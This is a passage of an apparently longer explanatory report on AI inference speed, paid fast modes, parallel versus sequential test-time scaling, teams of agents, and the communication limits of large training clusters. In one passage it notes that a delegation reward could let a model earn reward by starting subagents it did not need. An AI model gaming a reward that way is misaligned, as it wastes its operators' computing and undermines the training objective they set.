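Erdil compared these calculations, which are for 2022 hardware, with the speeds and prices of commercial providers in 2024. The simple model came within about a factor of two of the fastest services using Nvidia GPUs. According to the full model, one provider's combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B should have been impossible. Erdil concluded that the provider was probably using a shortcut called speculative decoding, but noted that it may instead have had faster communication software than he assumed.

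In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, then replaces that one. If it accepts each predicted token with a probability of 80 per cent, four predictions yield an average of 2.95 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the round takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the text appears 2.1 times as fast. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as the large model's alone. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding roughly doubled the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token.

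An agent could also store its weights less precisely, so it has fewer bytes to read. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 raises the efficient speed of Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens. However, rounding too coarsely can make the answers worse. The agent could also use a smaller model. Erdil finds that, as a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size, so a model a quarter as large runs twice as fast.

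New GPUs have done less for serial speed. Erdil puts the maximum for Llama 3 70B at 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 (released in 2017), 132 on the A100 (2020) and 152 on the H100 (2022). The speed of one chain of thought therefore rose 45 per cent from the V100 to the H100, less than speculative decoding can add on the same hardware. The main benefit was that reaching the maximum took 24 GPUs instead of 102.

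### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies make chips that avoid reading weights from separate memory. Groq's processor holds its data in memory on the chip, which delivers up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for an H100. But this memory takes up much more silicon per bit, and each Groq chip has only about 230 megabytes of it. A 100-gigabyte model would need more than 400 of these chips.

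Cerebras builds wafer-scale chips with 44 gigabytes of memory each, so three would hold the same model. Er (2026) writes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, published by Cerebras, that the weights stay on the wafers and each token passes through the layers from one wafer to the next. Er attributes the slowness of GPUs to their memory bandwidth. That fits the example with one GPU, but Erdil finds that message latency matters more when many GPUs share a model and the text is short. In that case, doubling memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by only about 20 per cent. Groq's chips had 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, yet in 2024 Groq was only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia hardware. A wafer may help with both bandwidth and latency, since messages between its parts never leave the silicon.

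OpenAI has bought this kind of hardware on a large scale. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would add 750 megawatts of "ultra low-latency" computing from Cerebras in stages through 2028. The companies did not disclose the price, but TechInformed cites press reports of $10 billion or more. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model for programming that generates over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

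In August OpenAI began offering a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times that of its Standard service. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol hasta 14 veces* (2026) cautions that these figures are maximums with no detailed method to support them. It adds that users also wait for the model to read their prompts and for outside tools to respond.

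Tests by Cerebras suggest how much this other waiting matters. Er reports that Ultrafast completed a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as Standard. If it generated every token 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 per cent of the original time went on something other than generating tokens. Even infinitely fast generation would then speed the tasks up less than ninefold. In another test, Ultrafast answered 2,500 exam questions in about 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5, a model from the rival company Anthropic, took 78 hours. This is weaker evidence for serial speed, because the questions are unrelated and a user could send them to many slower machines at once.

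On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a joint system in which Nvidia GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras wafers generate the answers. The fastest hardware does the serial part, generating the answers, as it would in the best machine for a job limited by Amdahl's law. The system also needs a fabric connecting the two kinds of machine, because the GPUs must send the stored results for each prompt to the wafers. The companies say the arrangement raises output per megawatt, and they aim it at the "premium range" of the market.

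### What buyers pay for speed

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. It generated text 2.5 times as fast for up to six times the price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Willison's blog post *Claude* (2026) said Anthropic was offering a 50 per cent discount until 16 February. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, it made the fast mode three times cheaper, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* (2026).

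OpenAI offers the same increase in speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?* reports that both companies charge twice the standard price.

| Service | Speed relative to standard | Price per million tokens, input and output | Price relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 2.5 times | $30 and $150 | 6 times |
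| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | up to 2.5 times | $10 and $50 | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5 times | $10 and $60 | 2 times |

By November, Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode* listed prices of $8 and $40 for the newer Opus 5.5. It describes fast mode as the same model in a faster configuration, which mainly speeds up text generation rather than shortening the wait for the first token. *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page from the reseller Vercel, adds that each request gets more computing. This would fit smaller batches, in which each user pays for a larger share of the hardware.

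Ultrafast had no public price when OpenAI previewed it. ITHome's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026) reported that OpenAI began selling it at the end of September for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, at $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens. Prompts over 272,000 tokens cost more. Developers get up to six times the usual speed, and users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, get up to eight times, or 300 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation also lists Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol.

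A buyer can work out the cost of each hour saved. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the Standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, then Standard generates about 54 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 200,000 tokens takes 62 minutes and costs $6, excluding the prompt. Fast mode takes 25 minutes and costs $12, so the buyer pays $6 to save 37 minutes, or about $10 per hour saved, whatever the answer's length. If Fast mode cost six times the standard price, the rate would be about $48. Both rates are lower than the hourly cost of an engineer who would otherwise sit waiting, but someone who plans to read the answer the next morning has no reason to pay extra.

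Erdil's paper gives another estimate of the value of speed. To match 2024 speeds and prices, he had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives. A token that arrives 2.5 times as fast would then be worth almost 16 times as much. If that were true of everyone, nobody would choose the standard service when the fast one cost only twice as much. The cube rule therefore can't describe all buyers at today's speeds, though it might describe users who were waiting for slower models in 2024, or it might make up for something missing from his model.

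Prices also depend on supply. The price of Anthropic's fast mode fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price in less than four months, and customers' time seems unlikely to have lost most of its value in that period. Cerebras's chief executive said in November that demand for Ultrafast far exceeded capacity and had led to usage limits, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, some customers would have bought more at the current price, so the price understates what speed is worth to them.

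### Human buyers and agents

These sales are good evidence that some people will pay at least twice as much for speed. Their reasons are mostly human ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast to investigate service failures, and its researchers use it to get through several rounds of work in a day instead of running experiments overnight. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er likes it because tasks finish before he has time to turn to something else. A program that can save its state and resume later does not lose concentration when it switches tasks.

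The *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for "long autonomous tasks where speed matters less". This also suggests that most buyers value speed less when nobody is watching the screen. But the guide is a seller's advice about typical customers, and an autonomous agent competing with another to finish first might need speed more than any engineer.

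The sales are even weaker evidence of what the models themselves would choose, because people choose the speed. In Claude Code, a person turns on fast mode, and in a company an account owner has to allow it first. Developers who use the models in their own software set the speed in each request.

An agent that could choose its own tier would face much the same calculation as a human buyer. It would weigh the $10 for each hour saved against how much an hour's delay would set back its goal, and against what else the money could buy. For the price of one fast answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have two answers at standard speed, generated in parallel. It would also have a reason not to change speed often, because Anthropic stores the processed text of a conversation separately for each speed. Switching to the fast mode late in a long task therefore means paying the full input price for the whole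 conversation again. With 500,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5, that would be $4, not counting output.

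## Experiments on language models: longer thought, more attempts, more agents

An agent's choice between buying one fast answer and two at standard speed should depend on whether its problems need longer thought or more attempts. Researchers study this by giving a language model a fixed number of tokens and comparing different ways of using them.

### Three ways to spend a budget

Suppose a model has a budget of 24,000 tokens. It can use them all on one chain of thought, which researchers call sequential scaling, or make six independent attempts of 4,000 tokens each, which they call parallel scaling. In the parallel case, a program then picks the most common answer, or a checker picks the attempt that looks best. A mixed strategy might make three attempts and revise each once.

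A vote helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, a vote among nine attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. If it gets the question right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. A reliable checker does better than a vote because one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts have a 90 per cent chance of including a correct one.

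Two strategies that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. At 80 tokens per second, a chain of 24,000 tokens takes five minutes, while six chains of 4,000 tokens running side by side take 50 seconds.

One long chain and several shorter ones can also use different amounts of computing for the same total number of tokens. Because a model rereads its stored results for every new token, a chain of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 readings. Six chains of *n*/6 tokens need about *n*²/12, or a sixth as many. Comparisons at equal token counts therefore leave out two advantages of parallel attempts, shorter waits and less computing per token.

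### Problems that need one long chain

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the length of the chain of thought matters a great deal. The model receives a starting point, two possible destinations, and a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks, and the model has to work out which destination is in the same network as the start.

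In the simplest version, each network is a single path. Suppose each step of the model's reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning does no better than a coin flip if it makes fewer than about half as many lookups as the path has links. Taking a vote among a thousand such chains doesn't improve the result. A chain long enough to follow the whole path always gets the right answer.

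They also built networks with junctions, where the model could take a short route, a long route or a dead end, and trained small four-layer models on them. Some models learned to write only the shortest route, while others learned to write out a whole search, including the wrong turns. On networks with five junctions, the models that wrote out their searches always found the destination, while the others had a measured success rate of 0.0 per cent.

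The models trained on shortest routes failed because they couldn't identify the right route and had to guess. A guess has a one in three chance of being right at the first junction and a one in four chance at each later one, so the chance of guessing right at all five is one in 768. Even with a perfect checker, a model would need about 1,770 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Each extra junction would multiply that number by four, so the number of short chains needed to match one long chain can grow exponentially with the number of junctions.

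Three open models, each with 32 billion weights, showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and extra attempts helped only above that length. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further brought diminishing returns, and making more attempts became the more efficient way to improve.

Unlike processors in a cluster, the short chains in these experiments could not exchange results. Processors that did so could combine the links of a path in pairs, as with the cup shuffles, and trace 1,000 links in about ten rounds. The experiments therefore show the limits of independent attempts. An agent whose processors had fast connections to each other could do much better with the same parallel hardware.

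Voting also does poorly when a model has to carry out a long series of simple steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared chain of thought with a vote among short answers from Gemma3 12B, a small model from Google, using the same number of tokens for each. Voting improved accuracy slightly, but chain of thought was far more accurate. An error in one step of a long calculation affects every later step, so reliability at each step matters more than it does for separate questions.

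### Revising an answer or voting on several

Most questions people ask language models are less sequential than finding a way through a network. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on graduate-level science questions. Each model had three, six or nine steps of up to 4,096 tokens. In the parallel version, each step was a separate attempt, and the most common answer became the final answer. In the sequential version, the model reread its earlier reasoning at each step and tried to correct it.

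The sequential version scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost one by half a percentage point. With six steps, the sequential version averaged 69 per cent across models and tests, and the parallel version averaged 54 per cent. The largest gap was for a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, which solved 77 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems by revising its work and 30 per cent by voting.

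The limit of 4,096 tokens per step may explain part of the sequential version's advantage. Reasoning models often need more tokens than that for hard competition problems. A model that ran out could continue in the next step in the sequential version, but had to start again in the parallel version. The gaps were mostly smaller on the science questions, which may need shorter answers. Each AIME test also has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

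Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that revision takes substantially longer, although they didn't measure the delay. If every step used its full allowance and all the parallel attempts ran at once, six steps of revision would take six times as long as the vote. They also asked a model to write jokes, and its independent attempts covered a wider range of subjects than its revisions did. This suggests a reason to prefer parallel attempts when an agent needs different ideas more than improvements to one idea.

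### When more thinking stops helping

Other experiments at equal budgets found the opposite. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on school and competition mathematics. When a model was ready to answer, the researchers made it continue by adding an instruction to wait and think more, which could eventually lower its accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were about 22 per cent more accurate than this forced thinking.

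*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison for two larger models, QwQ and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked each model to revise its answer up to 40 times, or to produce ten separate solutions. For the same number of tokens, the separate solutions included a correct answer to more of the questions. This measure, called coverage, counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, even if the model could not pick it out. An agent can benefit fully from high coverage only if it has a good checker, such as a program that tests whether code works.

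Revision can fail because the model keeps returning to the same answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls such answers attractors and argues that they are a common problem for sequential methods. It reviews earlier methods and finds no evidence that off-the-shelf models produce better answers by revising than by making separate attempts. Sharma and Chopra's results seem to be such evidence, unless the limit on each step explains them.

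The results may conflict because extra length helps a model that hasn't finished its reasoning but does little for one that has. A model following a path of 100 links still has useful work to do after 50. A model that has already solved an equation may only repeat the solution or replace it with a wrong one. Asking a model to check its answer gives it no new information unless something outside the model, such as a failed test, shows it where it went wrong.

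Better software may let a model think for longer before further thinking stops helping. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes that a model keep only a changing selection of its past thoughts in memory as it reasons, with the aim of keeping accuracy stable over long chains of thought. This should also reduce the stored data the model reads for each new token, so an agent would need less memory bandwidth to think for longer.

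### Long chains and many attempts together

The most detailed comparison of the three strategies comes from an AI developer's tests of its own system. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-weight ByteDance model to write, check and revise programs, then tested it on 456 difficult programming competition problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test.

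A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved 34 per cent of the problems. In the sequential version, the model wrote a program and judged it eight times. If any verdict was unfavourable, it used one of the criticisms to write a new version, and it could repeat this for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 separate programs and chose the one with the most favourable verdicts.

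| Strategy | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| Revision in 16 parallel threads | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision did better than separate attempts at every budget Zhang and colleagues compared, but it stopped improving at about 55 per cent. Running 16 independent threads, each with up to 16 rounds of revision, raised the result to 61 per cent but used about 15 times as many tokens. They suggest that parallel threads help after revision stalls because separate threads produce different approaches, while further revision of one program tends to keep the same one.

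They give no timings for the extra computing that improved accuracy, but the token counts allow a rough estimate. A single stream running at 80 tokens per second would take 26 hours to generate 7.6 million tokens. Sixteen streams of equal length, running in parallel, would take less than two hours, and less still if each thread's eight verdicts ran at the same time, since none of the verdicts depends on the others.

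The checker limited what the parallel attempts could achieve. In a separate test with an earlier version of the model, eight attempts included a correct program for 54 per cent of problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 48 per cent. A perfect checker would have added six percentage points without more attempts. An agent in this position might benefit more from spending money on a better checker than on more processors.

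These results also let us compare fast processors with extra ones. Suppose an agent has a deadline that allows a standard service to generate 70,000 tokens in sequence, enough for one attempt and one check. A service 2.5 times as fast could generate 175,000 tokens in that time, so the agent could revise its program and solve about 49 per cent of the problems. Recent fast modes cost twice as much per token, so this would cost as much as 350,000 standard tokens. If the agent spent the same money on parallel attempts at standard speed, it should solve at least 45 per cent. Paying for speed would therefore gain it a few percentage points at most. With a longer deadline, it could make the same revisions at standard speed for half the price.

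Simpler mixtures of parallel and sequential computation also work. *Learning to Refine* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on AIME problems. Each model made four attempts in parallel, then read them all and wrote a new answer. This beat a single attempt for every model. Part of the gain came from having four attempts, since a vote among them can also improve accuracy substantially. The method adds only one sequential stage, however many parallel attempts the model makes.

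The table below sets out the comparisons made at equal numbers of tokens.

| Source | Task | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Finding a route through a network | One long chain |
| *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* | Long series of simple steps | One long chain |
| Sharma and Chopra | Competition mathematics and science | Revision, in 43 of 45 comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Competition programming | Revision, by 4 points at 160,000 tokens |
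| *Does Thinking More always Help?* | School and competition mathematics | Parallel chains, by about 22 per cent at 16,000 tokens |
| *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* | Exam questions | Separate attempts, measured by coverage |

Sequential reasoning has its clearest advantage on tasks where each step needs the result of the one before, as the theory of computation would predict. On ordinary mathematics, whether it has an advantage depends on the model, how the model was trained to use long chains of reasoning, and whether the model had room to finish its first attempt.

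### Teams of agents

An agent in these experiments is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and choose its next action after seeing the result. Several agents can divide a job among themselves instead of each attempting all of it independently. They can also send each other messages, but writing and reading them takes tokens and time.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, tested nine models from three companies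 on six sets of tasks, and gave each team the same tools and instructions as the single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
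| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third looked at its operations. A coordinator then combined what they found. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and often didn't get far enough with any of them.

The Minecraft tasks involved making objects from raw materials, with each action changing what the agent could do next. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because looking up the recipe took a single action and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget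 on messages and had less left for planning.

The table also shows roughly how much communication helped. On the financial tasks, agents that never exchanged messages did 57 per cent better than a single agent, and agents with a coordinator did 81 per cent better, so most of the gain came from working in parallel and the rest from communication. On web research, independent agents did 35 per cent worse than a single agent, while agents that discussed the task did 9 per cent better. The independent teams may have done badly partly because the program that joined their results did so without comparing them or holding a vote.

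It is less clear how much of the gain came from extra computing. Kim and colleagues report that single agents and teams used the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial, but elsewhere they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the teams that gained little or nothing also used much more computing than a single agent.

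The study counts turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, but doesn't measure elapsed time. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. Even if four agents shared those turns equally and worked at the same time, each would need about seven. If the turns were equally long, the team would finish hardly any sooner than the single agent.

Teams helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This fits the results for software repair, where most single agents were above that level. But their full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. They also used only 20 tasks each for the software repair and computer administration tests, so each score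 on those tests is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

### Systems that AI companies have built

AI companies have reported larger gains from teams of agents, mostly on tasks that divide easily. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and assigns parts of it to several subagents. In Anthropic's own tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team could split the list of companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed to find the answer.

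Much of this gain probably came from extra computing. Anthropic says that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. It doesn't report how well a single agent would do with the same number of tokens as a team.

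A single agent may not be able to use that budget, though, because a language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Each subagent has its own window, so it can read many pages and then send the lead agent a short summary. Running subagents in parallel therefore gives the team more working memory as well as more speed.

The time savings came more clearly from parallelism. Anthropic's early research agents searched one source after another. Later versions ran three to five subagents at once, each of which could use at least three tools at once. According to the company, these changes cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. The company's best case, a tenfold speed-up, is plausible for a system that can run 9 to 15 searches in parallel.

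The system also lost time and tokens to poor coordination. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents with vague instructions repeated each other's searches. The lead agent has to wait for every subagent in a group to finish. If four searches take two minutes each and a fifth takes ten, the lead agent waits ten minutes. Anthropic said in 2025 that most programming tasks were less suitable for teams of agents than research was, because fewer of their parts could run in parallel.

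Another way to improve coordination is to train a model to delegate. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this for Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct a swarm of subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the formula for the reward that the directing agent received in training:

*r* = *r*(performance) + λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish).

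The first term rewards success at the task. The second rewards finishing faster than a serial version would, and the third rewards getting all the subagents to finish. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only success at the task mattered by the end. The early bonuses encouraged the model to try delegating, and removing them stopped it from earning rewards by starting subagents it didn't need.

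This formula has no penalty for using tokens. While the second term applies, a model can get a higher reward by saving time, even if its subagents use far more computing. A developer that wanted an agent to use less computing could add a penalty for each subagent. According to the source, Moonshot's account is a company report, and the company hasn't published enough detail for others to repeat the training. This makes it hard to tell how much of the swarm's performance comes from this reward and how much from the additional computing.

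An outside test suggests that running more subagents doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures how many subagents a model keeps running at once and how many times faster the work finishes than it would in series. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it didn't save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Amdahl's law limits the saving. If a lead agent plans for 20 minutes before four subagents each work for ten, the job finishes only twice as fast as in series. Waiting and repeated work reduce the gain further.

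### How many agents to use

A few studies have varied only the number of agents while keeping the tasks the same. Kim and colleagues tested teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents, using two of Google's models. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. Adding agents may help less when each agent is more capable.

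Larger teams also need more turns to coordinate. From the averages for different types of team, Kim and colleagues estimate the total number of turns for *n* agents as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team almost triples the number of turns. If the total budget is fixed, each agent has much less left for its own work. The researchers conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little left for reasoning. That seems to conflict with the best result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came from a team of seven. The formula is also based on only a few kinds of small team, so its prediction of 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation.

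*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a test of teams of AI agents on software development. Its title refers to a 1975 book by Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Agents used the fewest tokens each, on average, in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the average per agent and the total rose.

Eight agents aren't necessarily the cheapest team, however. If four agents use 250,000 tokens each and eight use 150,000 each, the smaller team uses one million tokens in total and the larger team uses 1.2 million. A buyer who pays for every token would choose the smaller team unless the larger one finished sooner or did better work. If all the agents worked at the same time and at the same speed, the larger team would finish in 60 per cent of the time and cost 20 per cent more.

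## Data centres: when one large cluster beats many scattered machines

A team of agents can coordinate by sending a few pages of text back and forth. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data, and this is the main technical reason AI companies put so many of them in one place.

### One step of training

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time. For each update, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text better. The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism. Each worker, which may be one GPU or a rack of them, keeps a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the batch. The workers then exchange their gradients, average them and make the same change to every copy. The next batch has to start from the new weights, so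 all the workers wait for the slowest one and for the exchange to finish.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the minimum data this exchange requires. If *N* workers each hold one number and all need the total, it takes at least *N* − 1 messages before any worker can know it, and another *N* − 1 to tell the rest. Each worker therefore receives about two numbers for every weight in the model, however many workers there are.

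DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. If each number takes 32 bits, a worker has to exchange about 43 trillion bits per update, and the model needed roughly 235,000 updates. The speeds in the table below come from two studies by Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) and *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

| Connection | Bits per second | Exchange time per update | Exchange time for the whole run |
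|---|---|---|---|
| One rack of 72 GPUs in a data centre | 28.8 trillion | 1.5 seconds | 4 days |
| Business internet line | 10 billion | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| Home internet upload | 60 million | 8 days | over 5,000 years |

For the whole run to take 100 days, each update has to finish in about 37 seconds. The rack would spend 4 per cent of that time exchanging data, or less if it sent some of the data while still computing. The same exchange would take over an hour on the business line.

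Engineers can also divide the model. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a few layers. If a batch moves through eight groups in one piece, only one group works at a time and the chips are idle for seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into 28 pieces reduces the idle time to 20 per cent. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's weights among chips. Providers use it to generate text faster, but it needs the fastest links.

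### Why a perfect cluster still has a limit

A company with more chips can give them more to do by enlarging the batch. But a batch only provides an estimate of the best way to change the weights, and once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. According to an approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, an update with a batch of size *b* achieves

1 / (1 + *B*/*b*)

of the greatest improvement that any single update could make, where *B* is called the critical batch size. A batch of size *B* achieves 50 per cent of it. Doubling the batch raises this to 67 per cent, so twice the computing brings only a third more progress. Beyond that point, a company gains more from making further updates, and those have to happen in sequence.

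Training therefore has a serial depth, which sets a minimum time for any run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each update requires 400 large matrix multiplications in sequence, each taking at least 9 millionths of a second, including the delay of messages between chips. An update thus takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, even with unlimited chips. Three months allows about 2.2 billion updates, or 8.6 × 10^15 tokens if each batch contains 4 million. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on 20 tokens per weight, so this is enough text for a model with 430 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). A larger run couldn't finish in three months on this hardware.

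Clusters become inefficient well before they reach this limit. As more chips share each multiplication, each does less arithmetic for every number it fetches or sends. With H100 GPUs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall noticeably in three-month runs of more than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. Cutting latency to a tenth would raise this threshold to 10^29, and making the links between all GPUs in the cluster as fast as those inside one server would raise it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31, so an agent designing a cluster would do best to improve latency and bandwidth together, as Omohundro's resource balance principle suggests.

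These results depend heavily on the batch size, because both limits rise with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times the assumed size, which would raise both limits about 250-fold if nothing else changed. A 2025 paper by Bergsma and colleagues suggests that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI's study of the power problem extrapolates from this to batches of 1.1 billion tokens for 2,000 trillion tokens of training text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had considered a similarly fast growth rate, which moved the efficiency threshold to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but they thought it rather optimistic. Money may run out first. They calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

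### The largest clusters

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

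Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power. In June, Epoch AI projected that the site would soon have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 GPUs. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. This implies that computing power per megawatt at these sites doubles about every two years.

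If a site with 1.1 million H100s ran at 30 per cent of its maximum speed for 100 days, it would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a seventh of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's efficiency threshold. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site would reach the threshold in about twenty months. However, a company may not use a whole site for one training run. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no fast network connects them.

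### Training across distant sites

Data parallelism tolerates distance fairly well because the workers exchange data only once per update. Epoch AI planned a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. The run would use about ten times the power of New Carlisle. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and with batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the sites would spend about 4.8 seconds computing each update.

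A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Transmitting the gradients takes nearly 200 milliseconds more, even at 6,000 trillion bits per second. The exchange adds less than 5 per cent to the length of the run, even if computing pauses during it. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

Tensor parallelism would be too slow over the same ring. If each of the 400 multiplications in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example had to wait 24 milliseconds for a signal, the waiting alone would take 9.6 seconds per update. Each site in the plan therefore needs a full copy of the model and its own fast internal network.

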